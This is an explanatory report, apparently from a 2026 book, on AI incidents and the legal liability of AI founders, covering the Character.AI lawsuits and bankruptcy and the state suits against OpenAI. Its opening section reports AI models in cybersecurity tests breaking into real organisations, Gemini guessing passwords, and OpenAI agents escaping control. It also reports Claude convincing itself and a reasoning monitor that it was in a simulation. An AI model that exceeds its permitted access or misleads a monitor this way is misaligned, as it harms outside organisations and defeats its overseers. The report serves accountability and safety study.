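According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations, all identified by 24 July. In the most serious case, Claude had got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed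 anything. Anthropic acted quickly once it began the review, but the earliest case had happened in April, about three months before.

In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found another intrusion, from January, that its first search had missed. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Anthropic found nothing else as serious. Anthropic also withdrew part of its July explanation. It had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models had been told they were in a simulation and said they believed it. By September, it thought the models had reasoned their way to that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it, and had been reckless.

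Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company paused its outside cybersecurity tests and some riskier training for several weeks. The company also built a monitor that blocks a model's attempt to leave a test environment and alerts a person. It asked every partner that tests its models with reduced safeguards to check that the test environment is isolated before starting and to watch each run live. A remaining weakness is that a separate monitor, which reads the models' written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the most worrying case because Claude's claims about being in a simulation also misled the monitor.

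Gemini broke into three companies in May during tests by Irregular, which had also run Anthropic's tests. Irregular says it told all the affected laboratories in late July, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). But 凤凰网's *Gemini入侵三家公司，谷歌为何数月后才披露？* (2026), a Chinese summary of *The Wall Street Journal*'s report, says Google heard about the break-ins in May. Google worked with Irregular on safer procedures and made sure the three companies knew, but the public learned of the break-ins only on 18 September, after the *Journal* had contacted Google.

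The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google did not think the incidents required public disclosure. Google argued that Gemini had not acted against its developers' intentions because it stopped each time it identified the target as real, and compared the model to ethical hackers who report the weaknesses they find. The comparison is weak because ethical hackers get permission first. In one case, Gemini guessed passwords until it got in. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that Google has not said which model was involved, so outsiders can't tell whether customers were using it.

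Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the cases linked to Irregular, which also involved Meta and OpenAI, were largely the result of one supplier's misconfigured test. On this account, the cases are weaker evidence that models try to escape their tests, but a laboratory's silence is harder to excuse, because a laboratory that hears of a shared fault can warn others who may have it. Britain's AI Security Institute found another case in its own testing. OpenAI says the institute told it on 3 August that models had gone beyond the limits of a test begun on 25 July.

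### Speed, candour and lost revenue

| Case | Harm began | Company knew | Public learned the main facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise collision | 2 October 2023 | By 3 October 2023 | 24 October 2023 |
| GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | 27 April 2025 | 29 April 2025 |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 21 July 2026 |
| Anthropic's first three cases | April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 30 July 2026 |
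| Google's three cases | May 2026 | Late July 2026, by Irregular's account | 18 September 2026 |

Harm went undetected longest where nobody outside the company could see it. Users of OpenAI's ChatGPT noticed its flattery, and Hugging Face's security staff noticed the agents. Two of the organisations that Claude broke into noticed nothing, so the fault stayed hidden until Anthropic looked for it. Monitoring is therefore most useful to a founder where customers are least likely to complain. The medicine company should have its pharmacist check conversations that ended politely for wrong doses, because angry customers will report problems themselves.

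OpenAI could respond quickly to the problem with GPT-4o because it had an earlier version to restore. Users could keep using ChatGPT, and the company lost little revenue by returning to a model that people had been happy with the week before. The response is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do about a fault that users enjoyed in a model it could not easily replace. X could also have returned to an earlier version, Grok without the editing feature, but it left the new one running because the founder was unwilling to give up something popular.

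Companies made larger sacrifices in 2026. OpenAI stopped training. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in the spring, before it knew of any break-in, and paused most new features. A listed company under pressure for quarterly growth would find that harder to repeat.

When a company discloses harm early, its first account will often be wrong, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had to correct theirs. But the corrections came from evidence they had shared with outsiders or gathered for them, and an organisation that Claude had broken into was better off with an incomplete warning in July than a complete one in September. Cruise did not face this problem, because it had the whole video on the first day.

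Companies are also less open when each decides for itself what counts as an incident. OpenAI's head of alignment, Kai Chen, told the *Journal* that a finding can be worth sharing even if it caused no harm, while Google's standard was whether the model had defied its developers. The law leaves most of that choice to the companies. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, but its definition of such an incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, and probably includes none of these break-ins. If the same deadline had applied whenever a model entered a stranger's computer without permission, Google would have had to report by mid-August.

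## Character.AI from its founding to bankruptcy

Character.AI, whose app lets people chat with invented characters, opened to the public in September 2022 and filed for bankruptcy four years later. During that time, several families blamed the app for harming their children, and the company slowly added safeguards that were missing at launch. Much of the detail comes from lawsuits, and the company settled the families' cases before any jury heard the evidence.

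### Leaving Google to move faster

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas were Google engineers who worked on LaMDA, a language model built for open-ended conversation. In 2021 they asked to release it to the public. Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies, but encouraged them to stay and keep developing the technology. They left that November and founded Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI.

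This account of the refusal comes from Megan Garcia, who later sued over the death of her son. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida repeated it in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), an order on whether her case could go ahead. At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the order does not establish Google's reasons.

Shazeer gave a similar explanation in an April 2023 interview excerpted in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026), the Kentucky Attorney General's complaint against the company and both founders. He said large companies worried about launching products that can say anything, and had to weigh the risk against the possible gain. He said a startup seemed the right idea because "you can kind of just move faster", and he wanted to "launch as fast as we can".

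Shazeer was describing something close to the judgment-proof problem. Google had far more to lose than a new company if a chatbot said something terrible, although the chatbot would be just as dangerous to its user whichever company released it. Google still became involved in May 2023, when it began supplying Character.AI with computing power in exchange for a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. Google has argued in court that it was only an investor and supplier, and that it neither made nor distributed the app.

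Kentucky's complaint puts these events in a different order. In June 2022 another Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, said publicly that LaMDA showed signs of sentience, and Google later dismissed him. Kentucky alleges that Google then decided not to release the model, and that Shazeer and De Freitas left and immediately founded their company despite knowing about these concerns. But they had left seven months before Lemoine spoke out, and the same complaint says they founded the company in 2021. The mistake weakens Kentucky's case only to a limited extent, because the founders launched Character.AI three months after Lemoine spoke out, when anyone who followed the news knew that a chatbot could convince even an engineer that it had feelings.

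### The LaMDA paper and the launch

Both founders also co-wrote a paper that dealt at length with LaMDA's safety, published a couple of months after they left Google. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team paid people to talk to the model, sometimes trying to provoke it, and to mark any reply that broke one of a list of safety rules. The team used these judgments to train the model to score its own possible replies and discard unsafe ones before the user saw them. The model's safety improved but remained below human levels.

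The paper also warned that people might mistake such a system for a human or think it has a personality, and that someone could use this to deceive or manipulate them. It called research into these risks vital.

Character.AI was offering chatbot characters within the year. In its first months, the site displayed a notice that everything the characters said was made up. It also had a filter for sexual content that annoyed many users. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether that filter was better or worse than LaMDA's. The company did not introduce a separate model for minors until December 2024.

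Kentucky alleges that the founders knew the product was not ready in September 2022, because they had not finished the safety work their own paper called for. The paper is public, and the founders can hardly claim they had never considered the risk of manipulation. But researchers routinely end papers with a list of unsolved problems, without meaning that nobody should release a product until those problems are solved. The paper's tests also rated individual replies, so a chatbot could pass every test and still harm a lonely teenager over several months. Finishing the safety work might therefore not have been enough.

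Character.AI has mostly defended itself in public by pointing to what it did later. When it announced in 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for minors, it called its measures "more conservative than our peers", as Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Even if true, this doesn't address an allegation about what the founders knew three years earlier.

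Shazeer treated false information as the main danger, and an AI friend as a safer product than an AI doctor. In a 2023 interview with Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had invested in the company, he said that a doctor would take longer to launch because it must not give false information, whereas a friend is just entertainment and can make things up. Yet he expected depressed people to use the product. *The New York Times* later quoted him as saying on a podcast that the technology would be "super, super helpful" to many people who were lonely or depressed. For depressed users, becoming attached to the chatbot may be a much greater danger than false information.

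Shazeer also compared the work to chemistry in the days of alchemy, and said the most fun part was to "throw something out there" and let people use it however they wanted. Helen Toner later used the same comparison as a warning at the Musk trial.

### Characters that imitate people

Garcia alleged that the app's characters imitated people by stuttering to seem nervous and writing "Uhm" and "Heh", and that the app showed three moving dots as if someone were typing. Many characters insisted that they were real people when users asked. The company acknowledged on its help page that characters "are good at pretending to be real".

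The company had a reasonable case for this design, since people who want to act out a story don't want the villain to keep reminding them that he is a language model. An adult who knows what the app is can enjoy a convincing character and then close the app. But the same realism makes the app harder to leave for someone who is 13, or who is using the character in place of a friend.

Users could also create characters by writing a name, a description and a fuller definition, then share them with everyone else. This gave the company a vast catalogue at almost no cost, but there were too many characters to check each one properly. One reviewer spending five minutes on each of a million characters would need about 40 working years. Some users created therapist and doctor characters, the kind of product Shazeer had said would need more care. In May 2026 Pennsylvania's medical board sued the company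 over a character that allegedly claimed to be a licensed doctor.

Character.AI could not put most of the responsibility on the people who wrote these descriptions. Garcia alleged that the characters' behaviour depended mainly on the company's own programming and training data. The company had built the app and trained the model itself, so it had no outside supplier to blame and could have changed how every character responded to talk of suicide. It could also have blocked whole categories, such as characters that claimed to be therapists, without reading millions of descriptions.

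According to the Florida court's summary of Garcia's allegations, the app was rated suitable for children 12 and over until August 2024. Its age checks relied largely on the birth date a user typed in. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), which summarizes a notice that state attorneys general filed in the bankruptcy, reports Kentucky's claim that the company's records showed more than 21.6 million American accounts by March 2025, more than 2.1 million of them with a declared age under 18. That is about 10%, but the true share was probably higher, because children have more reason to claim to be adults than adults have to claim to be children.

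### The death of Sewell Setzer

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023. He talked mostly to characters based on the television series *Game of Thrones*. Garcia, his mother, alleged that he became dependent on the app within a couple of months and felt he had fallen in love with one of the characters. He grew withdrawn, left his school basketball team and did worse in class. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and thought social media was the cause. He died by suicide in February 2024, shortly after a last exchange with the character.

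Nobody seriously disputes that Garcia's son used the app or how he died. Garcia alleged that the app caused his death, but no court decided whether it did. A jury would have had to consider the other difficulties in his life and what might have happened without the app. It would also have read his conversations, which record how the characters behaved, including sexual role-play with a child.

His parents and therapist saw that he was changing but did not know about the conversations, which the company stored while knowing nothing about the rest of his life. By ordinary commercial measures, he would have seemed a particularly satisfied customer, because he also paid for the $9.99 monthly subscription.

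Other cases took even longer to become public. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023 after confiding in the app's chatbots. Her family's suit, filed almost two years later, was one of three that families brought in September 2025, two in Colorado and one in New York, according to Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. Two Texas families had sued in December 2024, one alleging that a chatbot introduced their 17-year-old son to self-harm.

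### The safeguards the company added

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| By August 2024 | The app no longer has a rating of 12 and over |
| October 2024 | The company announces a pop-up message that directs users who mention suicide or self-harm to a crisis line |
| December 2024 | Minors get a separate model with stricter filters; users get clearer disclaimers and a notice after an hour of continuous use |
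| March 2025 | Parents can receive a weekly email about a teenager's time on the app and favourite characters |
| 29 October 2025 | The company announces an end to open-ended chat for minors and begins reducing their chat time |
| 24 November 2025 | Open-ended chat ends for users the company identifies as under 18 |

The company announced the October 2024 measures on the day that news of Garcia's lawsuit broke. One of them, a message with a crisis line, was simple to build, and the company had by then been in business for almost three years. The separate model was harder, but it came only four months after Google hired away the company's founders and many of its researchers, so a lack of expertise does not seem to have been the earlier obstacle.

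Parents received the email only if their teenager agreed to share the information. It might have shown Garcia how many hours her son was spending with one character, but it did not include their conversations.

Character.AI took its strictest safety measure 38 months after launch, when it ended open-ended chat for minors. This removed the product's main feature for a loyal group of users, and the company deserves some credit for doing so without a court order. But it may have sacrificed less than it seems, because every conversation costs money in computing power, and a teenager who chats for hours without paying can cost the company more than he brings in.

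The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that children could still reach open-ended chat by entering a false birth date, despite the company's new age checks. Minors could also still use a feature called Stories, which Kentucky says could produce romantic and violent scenes. The other states added that the ban on open-ended chat for minors was voluntary, so a future owner could reverse it.

The founders ran Character.AI through its launch and rapid growth, and left about five months after Sewell's death. Their successors introduced nearly all the restrictions on minors.

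### Google's $2.7bn licence

On 2 August 2024 Character.AI announced a deal with Google, worth $2.7bn according to Garcia's complaint. Google got a non-exclusive licence to the company's language model, rehired Shazeer and De Freitas, and took on several other key employees. Character.AI remained a separate company with the app, the users and any lawsuits that followed. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Shazeer has since moved to OpenAI.

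The founders therefore made a lot of money from a company that was bankrupt 26 months later. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Shazeer personally made hundreds of millions of dollars. The deal came less than three months before Garcia sued, but the timing does not show that anyone arranged it to avoid liability. Google had a strong reason to want Shazeer back, since he had helped invent the design behind almost all modern language models.

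The deal made it harder to hold the company responsible for harm, even if nobody intended that. Much of the money reportedly went to shareholders, while the company kept an expensive product and lost many of the people who understood it. The threat of a lawsuit also deters a company less if its owners can take out most of its value before the harm comes to light. Victims may then have to sue the founders or Google, as Garcia did.

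In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and several related ones on undisclosed terms. The agreement left no verdict on whether the app's design had caused the deaths. It does not prove the allegations, since a company may settle to avoid years of legal costs and a sympathetic jury. Kentucky sued Character.AI on 8 January, within days of the agreement.

### Why Character.AI went bankrupt

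On 12 October 2026 the company filed for protection under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, which lets a business keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself under court supervision. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company's announcement, blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Judging by the company's figures, the main problem seems to have been the cost of running the app, although that wording could imply it was the lawsuits.

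Character.AI spent $13.8m a month on computing in 2024. Its total revenue never exceeded $5.3m a month, even after it added advertising in 2025 and in-app purchases in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) takes these figures from 404 Media's reporting of a court declaration by Colin Adams, the chief executive. In 2024 the company was therefore losing at least $8.5m a month before salaries, and the first family did not sue until October of that year.

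The company then cut its costs by renting cheaper chips and adapting freely available models instead of training its own. From January to August 2026 it spent $56.1m on computing and $19.7m on staff, a total of about $9.5m a month. Even if every month had matched its best ever, and it had had no legal fees, rent or other expenses, it would have lost more than $4m a month. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company said its legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy, but that the business was unsustainable even without them.

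The ban on minors doesn't explain the gap either. The company's best month, before or after the ban, brought in $5.3m. Revenue would have had to be almost 80% higher to cover computing and staff alone.

Losing money does not by itself bankrupt an AI company. OpenAI loses far more than Character.AI ever did, and investors keep funding it because they expect growth. Koebler makes a similar comparison with OpenAI and Anthropic. Safety failures could have deterred investors from Character.AI, because anyone considering it in 2026 would have seen lawsuits over children's deaths, a state suing the founders and dozens of attorneys general asking questions. The market for companion apps was still growing. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) reports that these apps took $150m in mobile revenue in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much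 as three years earlier.

The most likely explanation is that high costs and weak revenue put the company in constant need of new money, and its safety record made that money harder to find. Investors also had other reasons to stay away. Google had hired the founders, and Adams said many other employees left because they doubted the company would survive. Confidential records of investors' decisions might show how much the lawsuits mattered. Without them, Character.AI is poor evidence that the market punishes unsafe companies, because it would probably have needed a rescue even with a perfect safety record.

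### Selling the app and its users' conversations

The company's most sensitive asset was its store of conversations, many of them about sex, self-harm or mental illness. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia told the bankruptcy court that they wanted any buyer to check ages using more than a birth date, limit minors' open-ended chats, add crisis safeguards, and remove characters posing as doctors or therapists. They also wanted users to be able to delete their data before a sale, and the buyer to train models on conversations only to the extent users had validly agreed. The states said they had been negotiating with the company over similar problems before it filed for bankruptcy, but had not reached an agreement.

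Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that Character.AI's draft contract for buyers contained none of the nine conditions the states had set. On 14 November, Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had been created the day before, as the opening bidder for the app and user data, at $10m. The judge accepted the bidder on condition that Character.AI disclose who was behind it. That was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

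The signed contract addressed privacy, age checks and minors only through promises by Character.AI that would expire when the sale closed. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, also reports that the contract required a court order protecting the buyer from liability for earlier conversations. Wanting that protection is understandable, since few would pay for a business with unlimited claims from its past. But the contract did not commit the buyer to any privacy or safety rules in return.

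Forty-two attorneys general objected on 23 November to the plan to auction users' private chats. The buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or honour requests to delete data, and could resell the data, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026). The states also complained that the company had told bidders more about its safety failures than it had told the court. The court had already ordered the appointment of a privacy ombudsman to examine the sale, as the states had urged.

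Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid that Character.AI valued at more than $32m (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) put the cash part at $24.7m. Disney agreed to pay another $20m for certain legal claims and a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's technology. A year earlier, it had demanded that Character.AI remove Disney characters, saying some of the chatbots were sexually exploitative. *Business Insider* reported that Disney was also paying $60m to hire 66 of the company's employees.

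The two winning bids come to about $52m, less than 2% of the $2.7bn in the Google deal. The sales still need the court's approval, and a hearing is set for 7 and 8 December. The company expects to complete the sales around the end of the month.

Character.AI says it will not transfer the accounts of users under 18, or any associated data, to the buyer. This is an important concession, but the company can exclude only the children it has identified. The states believe that years of weak age checks led it to classify many minors as adults. If a 13-year-old entered a false birth date in 2023, the buyer may therefore end up owning everything she told her chatbot.

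## When founders themselves are sued

Someone harmed by an AI product will usually sue the company that sold it, but a small company may not have enough to pay. Suppose a court orders the company with the medicine chatbot to pay a family $5m when it has only $2m. The family can take what the company owns, but it normally can't take the founder's house or savings. Under this rule, called *limited liability*, shareholders can lose what they invested in a company but don't have to pay the rest of its debts.

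Limited liability lets people start and fund risky businesses without putting everything they own at stake. It works reasonably well for those who choose to deal with the company, since a bank can charge a startup more interest or ask the founder to guarantee a loan. A child who gets a wrong dose had no chance to negotiate such protection, so when a company can't pay the damages it owes, known as the judgment-proof problem, the harm falls mainly on victims.

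### How the law can reach a founder

*Personal participation* is the most direct basis for suing a founder. Limited liability protects founders as shareholders, but it doesn't excuse what they do themselves. If a founder runs someone over while delivering a parcel for the company, both the founder and the company are liable. A founder who orders engineers to remove a dose check, knowing that it catches fatal mistakes, may be liable in the same way. The victim has to connect the harm to something the founder did or ordered, which is easier in a company of five people than at a laboratory where hundreds worked on the model.

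*Piercing the corporate veil* goes further, because it can make owners pay the company's debts. Courts usually reserve it for owners who have abused the company's separate legal status, for example by emptying its accounts to avoid a creditor. Founder control alone is not enough, since many legitimate companies have one owner who decides everything.

*Consumer-protection law* lets state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) act against people who took part in a deceptive practice, or who controlled it and knew about it. They don't have to pierce the corporate veil. In 2023 the FTC finalised an order against Drizly, an alcohol delivery service, after a breach exposed the data of about 2.5 million customers. The order also requires the co-founder and chief executive, James Cory Rellas, to set up a security programme at certain companies he runs in future. Drizly did not sell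 AI, but a similar order could impose requirements on an AI founder's later startups.

*The duty of oversight* applies to directors and senior officers. Delaware law, which governs many American technology companies because they are incorporated there, requires directors to try in good faith to set up a system for reporting serious risks to them, and not to ignore the warnings they receive through it. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no food safety committee and no regular process for learning about food safety. An AI company's directors could face a similar claim if they learn about safety tests only when the chief executive mentions them.

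However, directors owe this duty to the company, not to its customers. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, and any money they win normally goes to the company. An injured family might benefit only if the company went bankrupt and the money went to its creditors.

A founder who loses a lawsuit may not have to pay personally, because companies commonly promise to cover their directors' legal costs and buy insurance for them. But this insurance often excludes claims for bodily injury, and a bankrupt company can rarely keep its promise. The founder of a failed startup may therefore be more likely to pay personally than the head of a large laboratory.

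### What the judge decided in Garcia's case

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The founders argued that a court in Florida lacked *personal jurisdiction* over them, the authority to decide a case against them. Garcia conceded that the usual grounds for jurisdiction over people from another state did not apply, but argued that the company was the founders' *alter ego*, so the court's authority over the company extended to them.

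The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida took its test for an alter ego from earlier cases. A plaintiff has to allege facts that show three things:

1. The shareholder dominated and controlled the corporation so completely that it had no independent existence in fact, and the shareholders were its alter egos.
2. Someone used the corporate form "fraudulently or for an improper purpose".
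3. That fraudulent or improper use injured the plaintiff.

Garcia's complaint never used the term "alter ego". The founders said they had not realised she was relying on that theory, so their sworn statements did not dispute it. Judge Anne Conway found that some allegations in the complaint could conceivably support it. Garcia claimed that the founders had written much of the model's code and directed the staff. She also claimed that they had set up the company to get around Google's safety rules, then returned to Google and left it as a shell.

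In an order filed on 21 May 2025, Conway denied the founders' motion to dismiss the case for lack of jurisdiction. She did so without prejudice, so they could try again after 90 days, which gave Garcia time to gather evidence on the question. Conway did not make a final decision on whether her court had jurisdiction over the founders, and she did not find them liable for anything. She qualified a footnote about the negligence claims with the words "if the Court has jurisdiction".

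The order left open whether the court had jurisdiction over the founders. Tech Justice Law Project, whose lawyers were on Garcia's side, wrongly claimed in *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) that the founders "were subject to the Court's jurisdiction" because of their personal involvement in the product. The statement also overstates two other rulings by describing the language model as a product and its output as unprotected speech.

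Conway ruled more narrowly on both points. Strict product liability applies only to products, and she treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. On free speech, she held that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was speech. Other courts don't have to follow her on either point.

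### Kentucky's case against the Character.AI founders

In Garcia's case, the founders also argued that she had not alleged that they took part in or directed negligent conduct. The Kentucky Attorney General did allege this in a January 2026 suit, claiming that both men helped invent the product, personally wrote a substantial part of the model's code, and directed employees in the conduct at issue.

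The state then argues that the founders learned from their work on LaMDA, the earlier Google chatbot, that such a system could imitate consciousness and influence vulnerable people, and that they released one anyway. The state calls this "willful disregard for foreseeable harm" in its complaint. If a court accepts the argument, Kentucky won't need to prove that the company was a sham, because it can rely on what the founders did and knew.

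Their technical role makes this more plausible than it would be against most chief executives, who don't write their company's code. But writing a chatbot's code is not wrongful in itself. Kentucky will have to connect the founders to particular decisions, such as launching without adequate age checks or letting characters insist they were real people. It will also have trouble blaming them for anything the company did after they returned to Google in August 2024, including the age checks and the Stories feature that the state criticises in the same complaint.

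Kentucky also claims, in general terms, that the defendants were one another's alter egos and formed a single enterprise, but a court that applied the Florida test would want facts about how the founders misused the company. The complaint describes Shazeer as a majority shareholder, which is some evidence of control but not of misuse.

Character.AI's bankruptcy affects lawsuits against the company more than those against its founders. A bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against the bankrupt company, though states can usually keep enforcing consumer-protection law as long as they don't collect money. The halt generally doesn't protect founders who haven't gone bankrupt themselves. As of early December 2026, there was no reported ruling on whether Shazeer or De Freitas was liable to Kentucky.

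### The suits that name Sam Altman

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from telling his parents. They accuse OpenAI and Altman of launching GPT-4o, the model he used, after removing a safeguard that ended conversations about suicide.

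OpenAI called the death devastating but denied responsibility. It argued that Adam had been suicidal for years before he used ChatGPT and had sought information elsewhere, including from another AI service. It also said he had broken the terms of use and got around the safeguards by pretending to ask about a fictional character. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to crisis services or people he trusted.

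The 100 referrals are evidence that ChatGPT did direct him to help, but they may also help his parents' case, because a system that kept recommending help had plenty of signs that he was in danger. The argument about terms of use is weaker, since any company with hundreds of millions of users should expect some suicidal teenagers to break its rules. Most of these defences would protect Altman too, because he can't be liable for a death that the product did not cause. The case is still under way.

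On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also named Altman as a defendant. In its complaint, *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026), the state asks the court to hold him personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct". It accuses him of approving ChatGPT's features himself and of overruling safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists ten counts, including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. The state also seeks up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer-protection law. A violation counts as wilful if the defendant should have known the conduct was unfair or deceptive.

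Florida relies on Altman's participation, which fits the facts better than an alter ego theory would. Altman does not control OpenAI through a block of shares, so it would be hard to argue that he dominated it as a shareholder.

The most important claim against Altman personally is that he overruled the safety staff, but the complaint gives little support for it. Except for its claims about public statements, Florida makes all its claims "upon information and belief", meaning it believes them but may not yet have proof. The complaint cites a news report for an employee's criticism of the rushed launch, but no separate source for what Altman did. Emails or testimony from the safety staff could establish whether he overruled them.

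Even if Altman did overrule them, Florida would have to show that the decision led to harm. The tests OpenAI squeezed into a week were for catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons. More time for those tests might not have revealed how the model treated a suicidal boy over several months. Florida also quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o became too supportive, but OpenAI was describing an update from late April 2025, about two weeks after Adam died. Earlier versions may have had the same fault, though OpenAI's statement does not prove it.

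Florida has since also sought to stop OpenAI's development work, in a September filing in the same case (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). The state had opened a criminal investigation into the company in April.

Texas sued OpenAI and Altman on 23 October. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026) describes two claims, one for deceiving consumers about ChatGPT's safety and one for breaking a state law on children's safety online. Texas alleges that the free version does not check users' ages at all. It wants the court to keep ChatGPT from minors in the state. It also wants any new model barred from Texas until a court-approved independent evaluator has reviewed the model's safeguards, which would be a stronger outside check than OpenAI's directors have ever had.

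The Texas case does not independently confirm Florida's. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) quotes a press release from Attorney General Ken Paxton's office with a list of harms that matches a passage in Florida's complaint almost word for word. Paxton was also running for the US Senate with financial support from Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI. Texas had taken no action against Musk over Grok's sexualised images. These facts don't make the allegations false, but they are a reason to wait for evidence that a court has tested.

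OpenAI did not immediately respond to questions about the Texas suit. At the Musk trial, Altman answered the broader charge of dishonesty by calling himself "an honest and trustworthy business person". Florida quotes that testimony in its complaint. The Canadian province of British Columbia has also sued Altman and OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco, alleging that the company could have prevented a school shooting by warning police about how the attacker was using ChatGPT.

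### The state suits that name only OpenAI

Nine days before Texas sued, Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana filed separate suits alleging that ChatGPT coached children to harm themselves. Bot Mutiny lists OpenAI as the defendant in those suits, and both OpenAI and Altman as defendants in the Texas suit. In response to the eight states, OpenAI said it had built industry-leading protections for different ages.

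The California Attorney General's suit of 16 November, *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, is about a different kind of harm, the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in an environment with known flaws. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and "Does 1–100", invented names that California lets plaintiffs use for defendants they can't yet identify. The state might still add individuals, but Altman is not currently a named defendant.

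The state also accuses the company of misleading the public. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 occasions when it lost control of agents in testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. OpenAI said it was isolating its tests better and adding monitoring, and that the July attack had not affected its products or customer data.

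California seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of its unfair competition law, so the total depends on what a judge counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents counts as one, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 in total, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If the judge instead counts one violation for each of a million misled users, they would owe $5bn. The state also wants orders that would change how OpenAI tests its models. Those orders could bind the company and the people who run it without requiring Altman to pay anything.

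| Suit | Filed | Founder named | Main argument for reaching the founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia | October 2024 | Shazeer and De Freitas | The company was their alter ego |
| Raine | August 2025 | Altman | His part in launching GPT-4o |
| Kentucky | January 2026 | Shazeer and De Freitas | Their own work, orders and knowledge |
| Florida | June 2026 | Altman | His own decisions |
| Eight states | October 2026 | None reported | None |
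| Texas | October 2026 | Altman | Consumer-protection law |
| California | November 2026 | None | None |

### No founder has yet been held liable

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have held a founder personally liable for harm caused by an AI product. The settlement of Garcia's case was the closest Shazeer and De Freitas came to a judgment. Its terms are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether either man paid anything.

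In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash in which a driver was using its Autopilot system. The company's share of the damages was about $243m. Musk, who runs Tesla, was not a defendant.

Founders have so far faced more legal risk over what they told investors than over harm to users. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud, alleging that he had raised money by claiming that AI completed the app's purchases when human workers were doing most of them. Such a case is easier to bring than one about a suicide, because investors can produce the presentation that misled them and bank records of their payments, while a family has to explain why a person died.

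Most of the chatbot suits are also recent. Kentucky filed 11 months ago, and Texas filed in October. The lack of a judgment is therefore weak evidence that founders will keep escaping liability.

### Which AI laws apply to a startup

The best-known American AI laws leave out almost every startup. California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only to those that also had more than $500m in revenue the year before. A small laboratory with a model of that size would have fewer duties. The companies with the medicine chatbot and the maths tutor have no duties under the law because they rent their models.

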